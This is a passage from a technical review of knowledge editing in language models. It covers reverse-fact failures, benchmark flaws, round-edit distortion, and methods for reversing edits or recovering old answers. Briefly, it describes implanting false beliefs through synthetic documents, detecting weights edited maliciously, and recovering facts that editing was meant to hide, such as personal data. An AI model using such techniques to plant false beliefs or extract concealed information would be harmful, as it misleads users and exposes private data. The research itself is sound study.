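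On Qwen-3 8B, the weight editors ROME and MEMIT fail almost as completely as they did on GPT-J, again scoring below 0.3% on open questions. Their yes-or-no scores are higher, but the right answer is always "yes", so a model that became more likely to say "yes" after an edit would score higher without having learned the reverse fact.

Xu and colleagues also compared the answers' probabilities before and after editing. For most editors, the new reverse answer's probability stayed the same or fell, and the old answer's probability hardly changed. This fits the explanation based on keys, because "England" has its own key, which the edit to Paris did not change. IKE did much better because the fact is in the prompt, but when it failed, it also usually gave the old answer.

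Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that the first attention layer in such a model mixes the wording of the relation into whichever entity is visible, subject or object. In the models used in the other tests, by contrast, the words after a subject can't affect its key, and no comparable key forms for the object.

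One editor writes a single sentence in both directions, with a separate value for each. On BAKE's reverse questions, the share of correct answers rose from 22.4% to 63.2% for LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% for Dream-7B. Published editors for ordinary models gained less than three percentage points. Since the editor writes the reverse fact explicitly, the result doesn't show that the model infers it.

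Storing both directions would change how a contradictory pair behaves. Edit 1 in the family list would store Anna as David's wife under David's key, and edit 2 would then replace her there with Fiona. The hidden conflict would become a coverage edit, at least under David's key. Guo and colleagues did not test pairs of edits, so it is unknown whether the old answer under Anna's key would also change.

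### A benchmark from automatically mined rules

*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, published in June 2026, is meant to test whether an edited model also reflects the logical consequences of the edit, without people having to write the questions. The researchers sampled 1,000 questions from each of two editing benchmarks, MLaKE and MQuAKE. A program extracted the names in each question and looked them up in DBpedia, a public database of facts from Wikipedia. This left 831 questions from MLaKE and 961 from MQuAKE. AMIE3, a program that finds regularities in such databases, then produced rules, and a language model used the rules and facts to write new questions with answers.

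The researchers edited three sizes of GPT-2 with ROME, fine-tuning and KN, then asked the models about both the edited facts and the linked ones. The table shows some of the F1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one.

| Editor and model | MLaKE, edited facts | MLaKE, linked facts | MQuAKE, edited facts | MQuAKE, linked facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 16.36 | 8.67 | 4.21 | 1.91 |
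| ROME, GPT-2 large | 10.23 | 6.08 | 2.13 | 2.42 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 24.58 | 0.45 | 9.10 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL | 17.15 | 0.63 | 4.25 | 0.00 |
| KN, GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 14.26 | 4.67 | 18.53 |

The table doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that editors insert facts accurately. The best score on edited facts is under 25, and neither ROME nor fine-tuning produced any exact matches on the edited facts from MQuAKE. The researchers also conclude that editors fail on the consequences of edits, where scores are up to 24 points lower than on the edited facts. But a failed edit can't have consequences, so this gap is weak evidence of how well edits spread.

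KN's results are stranger still, since it did far better on linked facts than on the facts it had edited. The researchers credit it with better generalisation. A simpler explanation is that many expected answers don't depend on the edit. The published procedure for writing questions uses unedited facts from DBpedia and does not include the new object. One sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation and expects "author". An editor that changes little would do well on such questions, and KN's score of 1.34 suggests that it changed little. The published tables give no scores for the unedited models, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

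Some of the mined rules also have little to do with logic. Under one rule, a page has a particular main topic if two entries share a thumbnail image. Generating tests automatically would suit someone with a long list of edits, but they would need to check the rules and compute each expected answer from the edited fact. As it stands, this benchmark probably measures how well other facts survive an edit more than whether the model's answers reflect the edit's consequences.

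### Recovering the old fact step by step

*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tests whether an old fact can still be deduced from the edited model's other answers. In the main example, AlphaEdit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama3-8B-Instruct. The edited model may still answer that Harry is in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is at Hogwarts, which together imply that Harry's school is Hogwarts. In ConflictEdit's terms, the edit contradicts facts already in the model, so a single edit is enough to create the inconsistency.

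To find such routes, they ask the model to reason step by step about a fact, extract the facts in its reasoning, and build a graph from them. People then remove errors and add missing links. The resulting test set, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains of one to five questions, most with four or five. Each question covers one link.

Their main score, Indirect Fact Recovery, multiplies the probabilities of the original answers along a chain and divides the product after the edit by the product before it. The score averages these ratios across chains, giving a chain of n steps the weight 1/√n, so short chains count more. A score of 0 means the product has fallen to 0 for every chain, and a score of 1 means the products are, on average, as high as before. A second score, Preservation, makes the same comparison for single facts about other subjects, which the edit should leave mostly unchanged.

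In the Harry Potter case, the edit passed the efficacy test, but 80 of the 100 chains from Harry to Hogwarts remained active. The direct question had a recovery score of 0.20, which suggests that one of five sampled answers was still "Hogwarts". Two-step chains scored 0.81 and five-step chains 0.40. The overall score of 0.78 appears to be a mistake, because the scores for each chain length average about 0.63 under the published weights. The same formula reproduces the overall scores for AlphaEdit and ROME in the main comparison on Llama3-8B, shown in the table.

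| Editor | Efficacy | Indirect Fact Recovery | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.792 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| RECT | 0.708 | 0.487 | 0.823 |
| PRUNE | 0.875 | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.685 |

AlphaEdit succeeds most often on the direct question but leaves the chains with about half their strength. On Qwen2.5-7B, its recovery score rises from 0.11 for the direct question to 0.58 for four-step chains, so testing only the direct question makes the old fact seem much more fully erased than it is.

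ROME seems to do best at removing the old fact, but its Preservation is the lowest. If every link kept 69% of its probability, a five-step chain would keep only 16% of its strength, even if the editor had no specific effect on the old fact. Baser and colleagues also suggest that the low scores of ROME and PRUNE may mean these editors change too much. A low recovery score is a good result only when Preservation is high, and none of the five editors achieved both on Llama3-8B.

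Although the test has 1,406 chains, its efficacy scores probably rest on only 24 edits per model, because they are all multiples of 1/24 and there are 24 one-step chains. If so, AlphaEdit and PRUNE differ by two edits. The recovery score multiplies answers to separate questions, so it measures whether the links remain in the model, not whether the model would join them without help. A user could still reach the answer "Hogwarts" by asking the questions in turn.

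## Undoing an edit and checking what was lost

An edit can leave much of the old fact in place, as the chains back to Hogwarts showed. Writing the old object back can still restore the old answer without restoring the model's old probabilities. When Li and colleagues tested this in 2023, the old answer nearly always became more likely than its replacement again, but most of the other correct answers to the same question had become less likely than before the edit. They concluded that editing can do irreversible damage. This was too strong, because later studies restored much of the original behaviour, in some cases from the edited weights alone.

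### The round edit and the RoundEdit data set

A round edit replaces an object and then restores it:

e₁ = (s, r, o₁ → o\*) and e₂ = (s, r, o\* → o₁)

Here o₁ is the target and o\* is the intermediate object. Damage is hard to identify after a single edit because the model should differ from the original. A round edit should leave the model matching the original, so the original probabilities can be used as a standard.

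Li and colleagues checked whether editing damaged a model's other correct answers about the same subject. They chose relations that allow several objects, such as the schools a person attended or the awards a person won. They collected 5,000 subject-relation pairs from Wikidata, each with fewer than ten correct objects, picked one object for each pair as the target, and then built two splits of 2,500 cases each.

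In the easy split, the target is close in meaning to the other correct answers, so an edit that makes the target more likely could make the others more likely too. For example, when the question is where James J. Lovelace studied, the target is the United States Army Command and General Staff College, and the other answers include the United States Military Academy and the Naval War College. In the hard split, the answers are less alike. In one case, Uri Avnery won the Sokolov Award, the Right Livelihood Award, the Blue Planet Award, the Carl von Ossietzky Prize and the Bruno Kreisky Award. The first edit changes the award to Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic, and the second restores the Sokolov Award.

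Avnery's five answers are all awards, so the two splits differ only in degree. The wording of the answers may matter as well as their meaning, because two of Lovelace's schools begin with "United States", so an edit that favours one also favours the opening words of the other.

### Three measures of distortion

Let O be the set of correct objects, p(o) the probability of object o before any edit, and p′(o) its probability after the round edit.

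**Distortion** compares the two distributions over O, after rescaling each so that it sums to 1. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With m(o) as the average of the two rescaled probabilities,

D = ½ Σ p(o) ln(p(o) / m(o)) + ½ Σ p′(o) ln(p′(o) / m(o))

D is 0 when the rescaled distributions are identical, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

**Ignore Rate** is the share of the other correct answers that became less likely:

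IR = (number of o in O, other than o₁, with p(o) > p′(o)) / (|O| − 1)

**Failure Rate** is the share of cases in which the Ignore Rate is above 0.5.

D does not detect a loss that lowers the probability of every correct answer by the same proportion. If all five of Avnery's awards fell to a tenth of their former probability, the rescaled distributions would be identical and D would be 0, while the Ignore Rate would be 100%.

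The Ignore Rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts any fall in probability, however small. A drop from 12% to 11.9% counts as much as a drop from 12% to 0.6%. If an editor restored every probability apart from tiny random errors in both directions, about half of the answers would end up lower and the Ignore Rate would be near 50%. Rises don't count at all, so a score near zero means that the other answers stayed level or became likelier, and their probabilities may still differ from the original ones.

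### Results on GPT-J

The table gives the results for the hard split. Li and colleagues seem to have multiplied D by 100.

| Editor | Success (%) | D | Ignore Rate (%) | Failure Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 16.12 | 97.48 | 97.32 |
| MEND | 99.12 | 14.35 | 87.64 | 86.56 |
| ROME | 99.80 | 13.95 | 78.98 | 77.60 |
| MEMIT | 99.72 | 13.50 | 72.03 | 70.44 |

With ROME, 79% of the other correct answers became less likely. The 99.80% success score averages both edits in the round, so the restoring edit must have succeeded in at least 99.6% of cases. Success here means only that the target is more likely than the intermediate object.

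On the easy split, the Ignore Rate falls to 67% for ROME and 57% for MEMIT, but it stays at 96% for fine-tuning and 91% for MEND. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that ROME and MEMIT spread an edit to answers with related meanings, while the two gradient-based editors don't. The evidence from GPT-2 XL is weaker, with a gap between the splits of 7 points for ROME, 6 for fine-tuning and 3 for MEMIT.

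### A worked example with five answers

Suppose the original model gives Avnery's awards the invented probabilities in the middle column. A round edit then raises the Sokolov Award's probability to 96% and reduces the others proportionally.

| Answer | Before (%) | After the round edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sokolov Award (target) | 20 | 96 |
| Right Livelihood Award | 12 | 0.6 |
| Blue Planet Award | 10 | 0.5 |
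| Carl von Ossietzky Prize | 5 | 0.25 |
| Bruno Kreisky Award | 3 | 0.15 |
| All other answers | 50 | 2.5 |

All four other awards became less likely, so the Ignore Rate is 100% and the case counts as a failure. D is 0.24, or 24 on the scale of the results above. Yet the edit only promoted the target. The other four keep their order, and the Right Livelihood Award is still four times as likely as the Bruno Kreisky Award.

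The loss occurs because probabilities sum to 1. If the target has probability p′(o₁), all other answers together can have at most 1 − p′(o₁). The four awards started with a combined 30%, so their total must fall once the target passes 70%.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original object an average probability of 4.5%. After a single edit, the new object averaged 87% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. Neither editor aims to restore the original object's earlier probability, so a round edit tends to leave that probability higher than before.

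This explains only part of the distortion. If the original model gave its main answer a probability of about 5%, it probably gave many of the other correct answers less than 1%. The 13% that ROME left over would have been enough for those to rise, but most of them fell. The limit also matters less on some models. On the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, Holmov and colleagues found that ROME raised the average from about 0.002% to only 0.02%.

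### What the detour adds

The one-layer formula for ROME also points to the target as a source of the damage. Let y be the layer's original output for Avnery's key k, v\* the value for the intermediate object, and v₁ the value that the editor computes when it restores the Sokolov Award. With u = C⁻¹k / a, the two updates are

Δ₁ = (v\* − y)uᵀ and Δ₂ = (v₁ − v\*)uᵀ

The two updates sum to (v₁ − y)uᵀ, so the intermediate value cancels out. The final weights are the same as if a single edit had written v₁ into the original model. They match the original weights only if v₁ = y, and optimizing v₁ for a high probability gives no reason to expect that.

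The calculation is approximate, like the earlier one for Paris and Nice. It predicts that writing the Sokolov Award directly into the unedited model should distort the probabilities of the other awards about as much as replacing it with the Mongolian title and then restoring it. Li and colleagues did not include this control, so their results show that writing an object into the model changes the probabilities of its alternatives, but not how much of that change comes from having replaced the object first.

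### Restoring several answers at once

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Multi-Label Edit, which uses MEMIT's batch mode to write three of the correct objects together instead of only the target. The table shows its effect on GPT-J.

| Score | MEMIT, hard split | With Multi-Label Edit, hard split | MEMIT, easy split | With Multi-Label Edit, easy split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 99.72 | 80.34 | 99.52 | 93.96 |
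| D | 13.50 | 2.72 | 6.44 | 2.11 |
| Ignore Rate (%) | 72.03 | 3.84 | 56.91 | 2.48 |

Distortion fell sharply, but so did success on the hard split. Because success averages both edits, the restoring edit may have suffered more than the average shows. If the first edit still succeeded almost every time, the restoring edit succeeded in only about 61% of cases. On GPT-2 XL, success on the hard split fell much less, from 88.12% to 86.64%.

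Both effects probably occur because MEMIT averages edits that share a key. The mean of three value vectors promotes each object less strongly than that object's own vector would, which leaves more probability for the other objects and gives the target a smaller lead. Less similar objects may have value vectors that are further apart, which would be consistent with the larger loss of success on the hard split.

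The method also trains on some of the answers that the Ignore Rate counts. In Avnery's case the measure covers four awards, and if the three edited objects include the target, the edit directly promotes two of those four. This overlap can't explain the whole gain when there are five correct answers, because even if every fall occurred among the two untrained awards, an Ignore Rate of 3.84% would mean that only about 8% of those fell. But when a set has only three correct answers, the edit may promote every answer the measure counts. Scoring trained and untrained answers separately would show how much of the gain extends to the untrained ones.

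To use the method, an owner has to know the other correct answers in advance. A knowledge base can supply them for awards and schools. The set-based editing that Wei and colleagues propose needs the same information.

### Subtracting a saved update

An owner who kept a copy of the original weights can undo every edit by loading that copy. Saving the update from each edit also helps. If the last edit added Δ to the weights, subtracting Δ removes it, apart from rounding errors.

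Subtracting an earlier update is less safe when a later edit used the same key. In the one-number example, with Paris at +1 and Nice at −1, suppose ROME makes both edits. The output for Clara's key goes from 0 to +1 and then to −1, so the Nice update contributes −2. If the owner withdraws the Paris edit by subtracting its +1, the output moves to −2, past the target of −1 for Nice. It is safer to subtract both updates in reverse order and then reapply the Nice edit.

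Editing methods that store each new fact in a separate, removable module avoid this problem. They leave the original weights unchanged, so removing every module restores the original model exactly.

### Removing an edit from the edited weights alone

Someone who downloads a model that another person has edited, perhaps maliciously, may have neither the original weights nor a list of the changes. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a training-free method for reversing edits in this situation.

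It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple rank-one matrices in order of size:

W = σ₁x₁z₁ᵀ + σ₂x₂z₂ᵀ + σ₃x₃z₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …

ROME's update is a rank-one matrix. If it is large compared with the rest of W, it should resemble one of the leading terms, and dropping the first k terms should remove it. The cosine similarity between the update and the leading term was 0.98 on GPT-2 XL, 0.77 on GPT-J, and only 0.20 on LLaMA3-8B, where the edit was spread over several terms.

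Youssef and colleagues tested the method on 310 edits from CounterFact, one edit per model. They checked whether the next token matched the original model's. They also measured the KL divergence from the original model's next-token distribution, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. The table gives the results for ROME with the first 15 terms removed.

| Model | Top token matches the original (%) | Still gives the edited answer (%) | KL divergence before removal | KL divergence after removal |
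|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 93.87 | 0.97 | 6.038 | 0.009 |
| GPT-J | 78.71 | 2.26 | 11.567 | 0.219 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.00 | 6.45 | 10.068 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.58 | 24.52 | 8.988 | 1.534 |

The GPT-2 XL row is the clearest evidence against the claim that the damage is irreversible. The KL divergence fell almost to zero, and it covers every possible next token, including the first tokens of other correct answers. These were single edits, not round edits, but the cancellation above implies that a round edit with ROME should leave a similar rank-one change.

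The two measures can rank models differently. LLaMA3-8B regained slightly more of its top tokens than GPT-J, but its distribution stayed, on average, almost three times as far from the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of this distance is twice the average, which suggests that a minority of failed reversals account for much of the average.

A changed top token also counts as a failure even when the meaning stays the same. After "David Beckham is a professional", the original GPT-2 XL continued with "soccer player" and the repaired model with "footballer", which means the same thing. After "National Highway 45 is located in the country of", the meaning did change, from Georgia to Mexico.

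Removing leading terms could also damage knowledge unrelated to the edit. On six language tasks, repaired LLaMA3 models did about as well as edited ones, but this comparison leaves out the original model. In a more direct test on ordinary Wikipedia text, Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 terms and counted how many different continuations each model produced. Unedited GPT-J produced 1.37 on average and edited GPT-J produced 2.46. The removal changes little in an unedited model, so an unusually high count can reveal that someone has edited the weights.

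Other editors' changes are harder to remove. For single MEMIT edits, the best match with the original was 55% on Qwen2.5-7B and 75% on Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit uses a projection that makes its changes hardly appear among the leading terms. On LLaMA3-8B, the best result was 64%, which required removing 2,162 terms, more than half of the matrix's total. After batches of 1,000 edits, the best results for MEMIT ranged from 47% to 67%.

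### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Dropping the leading terms removes every edit, so if the owner of the family list did this to undo a mistaken edit about Anna's husband, they would also lose the edit about Clara's new home. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to reverse chosen edits while keeping the rest, again without the original weights.

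Their method multiplies each entry of the vectors xᵢ and zᵢ in the leading terms by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and then rescales the vectors to their original length. It trains the gates so that the model's next-token distribution for each chosen fact approaches that of a reference model, the edited model without its leading terms. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the subject's last one.

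The comparison method is closer to a round edit. It uses AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back, but it targets the reference model's whole next-token distribution instead of a single object. Matching that distribution doesn't require pushing the old answer's probability towards 1.

The table shows what happened after Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits with ROME and then reversed 50 of them. They compared the reversed facts with the original model and the remaining facts with the edited model.

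| Data and model | Method | Remaining facts, same top token (%) | Reversed facts, same top token (%) | Reversed facts, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | No reversal | 100 | 21 | 3.182 |
| | Re-editing | 85 | 85 | 0.125 |
| | Gates | 74 | 96 | 0.022 |
| CounterFact, LLaMA3-8B | No reversal | 100 | 28 | 3.448 |
| | Re-editing | 91 | 76 | 0.284 |
| | Gates | 84 | 76 | 0.336 |
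| ZsRE, GPT-2 XL | No reversal | 100 | 6 | 5.155 |
| | Re-editing | 47 | 99 | 0.194 |
| | Gates | 77 | 97 | 0.389 |
| ZsRE, LLaMA3-8B | No reversal | 100 | 3 | 6.510 |
| | Re-editing | 86 | 61 | 0.303 |
| | Gates | 87 | 73 | 0.487 |

Re-editing removed more than 90% of the divergence in all four settings. This supports the view that much of the distortion in RoundEdit came from aiming at a single object, but it isn't a direct test because the two studies used different prompts, data and measures. In the last setting, the gates restored more top tokens than re-editing did but left the distribution further from the original.

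Re-editing kept more of the remaining edits on CounterFact, while the gates usually kept more on ZsRE. Jiang and colleagues suggest that re-editing does more harm on ZsRE because subjects recur in that dataset, which fits the earlier evidence on facts that share a key. Re-editing is the simpler method and may be enough for a single mistaken edit. When Jiang and colleagues reversed one ZsRE edit at a time on LLaMA3-8B, re-editing preserved 99.5% of the remaining top tokens. It restored 77% of the reversed ones, compared with 66% for the gates.

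Both methods depend on the reference model, so they reproduce its errors. For AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, the reference model's top token matched the original model's for only 51% of the reversed facts. Re-editing also reached 51%, and the gates reached 50%.

The scores in the table come from reworded prompts, the same kind that the gates trained on. Some are loose rewordings, such as "Sal Mosca is incredible at", which helps explain why a fifth of the CounterFact answers on GPT-2 XL matched the original before any reversal. The original editing prompts are a harder test. On Mistral-7B with CounterFact, reversal reduced the divergence on those prompts from 7.211 to 1.420, compared with 0.103 after reversal on the rewordings. An owner who checks a reversal should include the exact prompt that made the edit.

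A matching first token doesn't guarantee the same answer either. Jiang and colleagues forced edited models to begin with the original model's first token, then compared up to ten of the tokens that followed with the original's. On CounterFact, between 37% and 57% of these later tokens matched. They consider this high enough to justify training on the first token alone, but roughly half of the later tokens still differed.

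### Recovering old answers with a mask

Holmov and colleagues asked whether one fixed change could undo many different edits. They used 3,000 CounterFact edits from ten relations to train a mask that sets selected entries of the edited matrix to zero, then tested it on 1,700 new edits from the same relations. Training requires the original answers and the original model's outputs, so the method is more useful for testing what an edited model retains than for repairing one without a copy of the original model.

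The table gives the results on the new edits. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Editor and model | Old answer likelier than new (%) | Top token matches the original (%) | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, edited | Perplexity, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 82 | 77 | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 79 | 72 | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.14 |
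| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 68 | 66 | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.76 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 74 | 78 | 17.80 | 17.90 | 19.00 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 78 | 65 | 9.46 | 10.78 | 12.53 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 70 | 60 | 7.43 | 7.66 | 7.74 |

The mask brought back most of the old answers but did not return the models to their original state. In four of the six cases, perplexity was higher with the mask than with the edit alone. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the mask repaired much of the damage to general text, but perplexity was still 44% above the original. Checking whether the old answer is likelier than the new one is also the weaker of the two answer scores, because it ignores whether a third answer is likelier than both.

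Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress old facts instead of erasing them. In their analysis, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, attention in later layers responds to it too strongly, and the mask removes this response. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The recovery is less surprising than their conclusion may suggest, because ROME adds an update to the original matrix that changes the layer's response along only one input direction. The edited matrix therefore still contains most of the original information. The mask may also have lowered ROME's success rate simply by disabling the entries that ROME has to change.

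### Recovering old answers with a prompt

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the ThinkEval researchers, recovered old answers without changing the weights. Their method, MEMENTO, places the same 16 trained vectors in front of the question for every fact. They trained the vectors on 1,000 CounterFact edits and tested them on 1,000 others, with five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA3-8B.

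On average, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80.07% of the held-out edits, a relative improvement of 9.58% over the mask. The gain was largest for MEMIT on LLaMA3, where recovery rose from 62% to 84%, but the mask did better for two of the five editors on GPT-2 XL. A second version, which uses ordinary text instead of trained vectors, recovered 49.0%. Finding that text requires access to the model and to a set of original answers, but anyone who can type a question can then use it. A fact that an owner edits a model to hide, such as personal information, may therefore still be recoverable.

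These scores again cover only the top prediction. The training includes a term that pulls the edited model's distribution towards the original's, but a matching top prediction doesn't show how close the rest of the distribution came.

The results on held-out facts are also limited as evidence about any single fact, because a trained prefix could learn which answers are common for each relation and sometimes guess correctly. CounterFact uses few relations, and many of the true answers recur, such as "French" for a person's mother tongue. The same concern applies to the mask, since its test edits came from the relations it was trained on.

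MEMENTO also improved the factual recall of unedited models, by 53.9% relative to ordinary questions. The prefix may therefore help a model retrieve facts in general, as well as counteract an edit. The recovery score can't separate these effects. If the prefix helps an edited model correctly answer a question that the original model got wrong, the score counts this as a failure to recover.

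## Why weight editors do not keep inserted facts consistent

An edited model can contain both an old fact and its replacement, which is why a mask or a prompt can bring the old answer back. Weight editors do not compare the old fact with the new one, or inserted facts with each other. The model might in principle resolve such contradictions itself, but its training includes little of this. Many pairs of edits also have no single correct result.

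### What the editor minimises

MEMIT chooses the weight change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K − M‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − M₀‖²

The first part, the error on the new edits, has one term per edit. For edits 1 and 2 in the family list, which make David Anna's husband and Fiona David's wife, it is

‖(W + Δ)k₁ − v₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)k₂ − v₂‖²

Here k₁ is the key for "Anna" and k₂ the key for "David". The keys point in different directions, so some matrix makes both terms zero. If edit 2 had named Anna as David's wife, only v₂ would change, and both terms could still be zero. A contradictory list of edits can therefore fit the objective as well as a consistent one.

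To penalize a contradiction, the editor's objective would need a term that depends on both answers together. One candidate is the probability of "David" after "Anna's husband is" multiplied by the probability of "Fiona" after "David's wife is", which is large only if the model is likely to give both answers. Someone would have to supply the rule that makes these answers contradictory. The term also depends on every layer after the edited one, so its minimum has no simple formula like MEMIT's. The editor runs the whole model when it computes a value, but only for one edit at a time and with prompts about that edit. Fine-tuning also lacks such a term, because its loss only adds up the errors on the stated sentences.

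The second part of the objective, which protects existing knowledge, can penalise a change that an edit requires. For example, the answer to "Fiona's husband is" should become "David" after edit 2, but the objective penalises that change if K₀ includes keys similar to Fiona's.

The specificity score has a similar effect. Li and colleagues describe a test that uses triples with the same relation and object as the original fact but a different subject. Suppose Clara has a brother, Paul, and the model names Ben as the father of both. Edit 3 changes Clara's father to George. Paul's triple fits the description, so the test could include it and count "Ben" as the right answer. If the two are full siblings, Paul's father should change as well, but an editor that made this change would lose a point. The score is misleading only when the neighbouring fact follows from the edit. Most CounterFact edits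 are little affected, since one person's mother tongue, for example, seldom depends on another's.

### What the editor remembers

The history term records only the keys of earlier edits, as a sum of matrices kkᵀ. The edits that move Clara to Paris and to Nice therefore add identical matrices to the sum, with no record of the object, source, date or order. Someone with Clara's key could check whether it lies in the span of the earlier keys, which might suggest that a previous edit concerned her, but they could not find out what that edit changed.

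Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT fail to update related facts because they suppress the old fact instead of replacing it. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score rose from 0.13 to 4.55, but the later MLP layers behaved much as they did for the original fact. If an edit changes the capital of France from Paris to Lyon, the model may therefore still use the original fact to answer other questions about France. Suppression can explain only part of the failure, because even completely replacing the fact under Anna's key would leave the output for David's key unchanged.

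A database can prevent this kind of contradiction. Suppose the family's facts are stored in a database that requires marriages to match from both sides and allows one spouse at a time. If David is already recorded as Anna's husband when someone submits edit 2, the database finds the existing marriage and rejects the new entry. This keeps the database consistent, but a person still has to find out who David's wife is. The database needs a readable record of the stored facts, a set of rules, and a check that runs before each change. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have none of these, though some newer systems run such a check before the editor starts.

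### Whether the model could revise its own facts

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) doubt that an edit can trigger a model to revise its other beliefs. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model has one coherent set of beliefs, so some setting of the weights should add a new belief and adjust all the others accordingly. But an editor only takes a few gradient steps to make "Cowboy Carter" more likely after "Beyoncé's last studio album is", and they see no reason why those steps should lead to that setting. The steps resemble ordinary next-token training, which uses a fixed collection of text. Later training on people's ratings also uses a fixed set of labels. Neither kind of training requires the model to take in a new fact and work out what else must change, so the model may not have learned a revision procedure that an edit could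 activate.

The argument is stronger for changes to the weights than for information in a prompt. Training text includes corrections and news reports that replace earlier ones, so a model can learn to continue a passage in which a fact changes. This may be one reason putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better than weight editing on reverse questions. But reading a correction does not change the weights, and learning to use corrections in text does not teach a model how its weights should change.

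Hase and colleagues also question whether a model has a single set of beliefs. A model learns from text by many authors and may reproduce different views in different contexts, so an edit made without context might affect only some of them. When an edit fails to update related facts, the cause could therefore be the editor, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or training that rewards imitating inconsistent text.

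Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) report a contrary result in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. First, they replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained the model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition included one of two random tags. One tag marked definitions that always agreed with the answers, and the other marked definitions that never did. In the second stage, they trained the model only on new definitions, all accurate. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if the definition had the tag that was reliable in the first stage.

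The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, and it first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters. It didn't extend to every kind of question. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a new tag did better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result. For such questions, the two original tags made a difference only if the definition put the person's name last, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect to the reversal curse.

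Ordinary training can therefore affect how readily a model absorbs later statements. Weight editors cannot easily benefit from this, because a triple has no tag for its source, and ROME and MEMIT solve for an update from keys and values instead of training on the text. Learning which source to trust is also a different skill from working out what a fact implies.

A newer experiment suggests that fine-tuning on many varied documents can make a model apply an inserted fact more consistently. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, including invented news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then often used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing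 code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, which received the same material as a series of single-sentence edits, often inserted one aspect of a fact but failed to make related answers agree with it.

The documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the false fact was true. The description included some of the fact's implications, so part of the consistency came from the text and not from the model's own inference. The method was also less reliable for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues normally implanted one fact at a time, so their main results don't show what happens when two implanted facts conflict.

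### Revising beliefs with as little loss as possible

Even a perfect reasoner would need more information than a list of edits provides. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name belief revision. The dominant theory is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the standard definition. An agent's beliefs form a set K that includes everything its members imply, and revising K by a new sentence p means

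K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up enough of its beliefs K that the rest no longer imply that p is false (K ÷ ¬p). It then adds p and whatever follows from p and the remaining beliefs. The result must contain p and must be consistent unless p contradicts itself. The agent should also give up as few beliefs as possible.

That last requirement often leaves several options. In Li and colleagues' reverse edit, the first edit makes Jacques Marie's husband, and the second makes Maurice Jacques's wife. Suppose that after the first edit an agent has three basic beliefs:

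- Marie's husband is Jacques.
- If one person is another's husband, the second is the first one's wife.
- Nobody has two wives at once.

Together these three beliefs imply that Jacques's wife is not Maurice. Giving up any one of them is enough to accept the second edit without contradiction, so there are three ways to revise the beliefs while giving up as little as possible. AGM uses a selection function to choose among such options, but its basic postulates don't determine which one to choose. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their usefulness, so that an agent gives up a single fact before a general law. Under this ranking, the agent would give up Marie's marriage to Jacques, as Li and colleagues expect, but neither edit includes the ranking.

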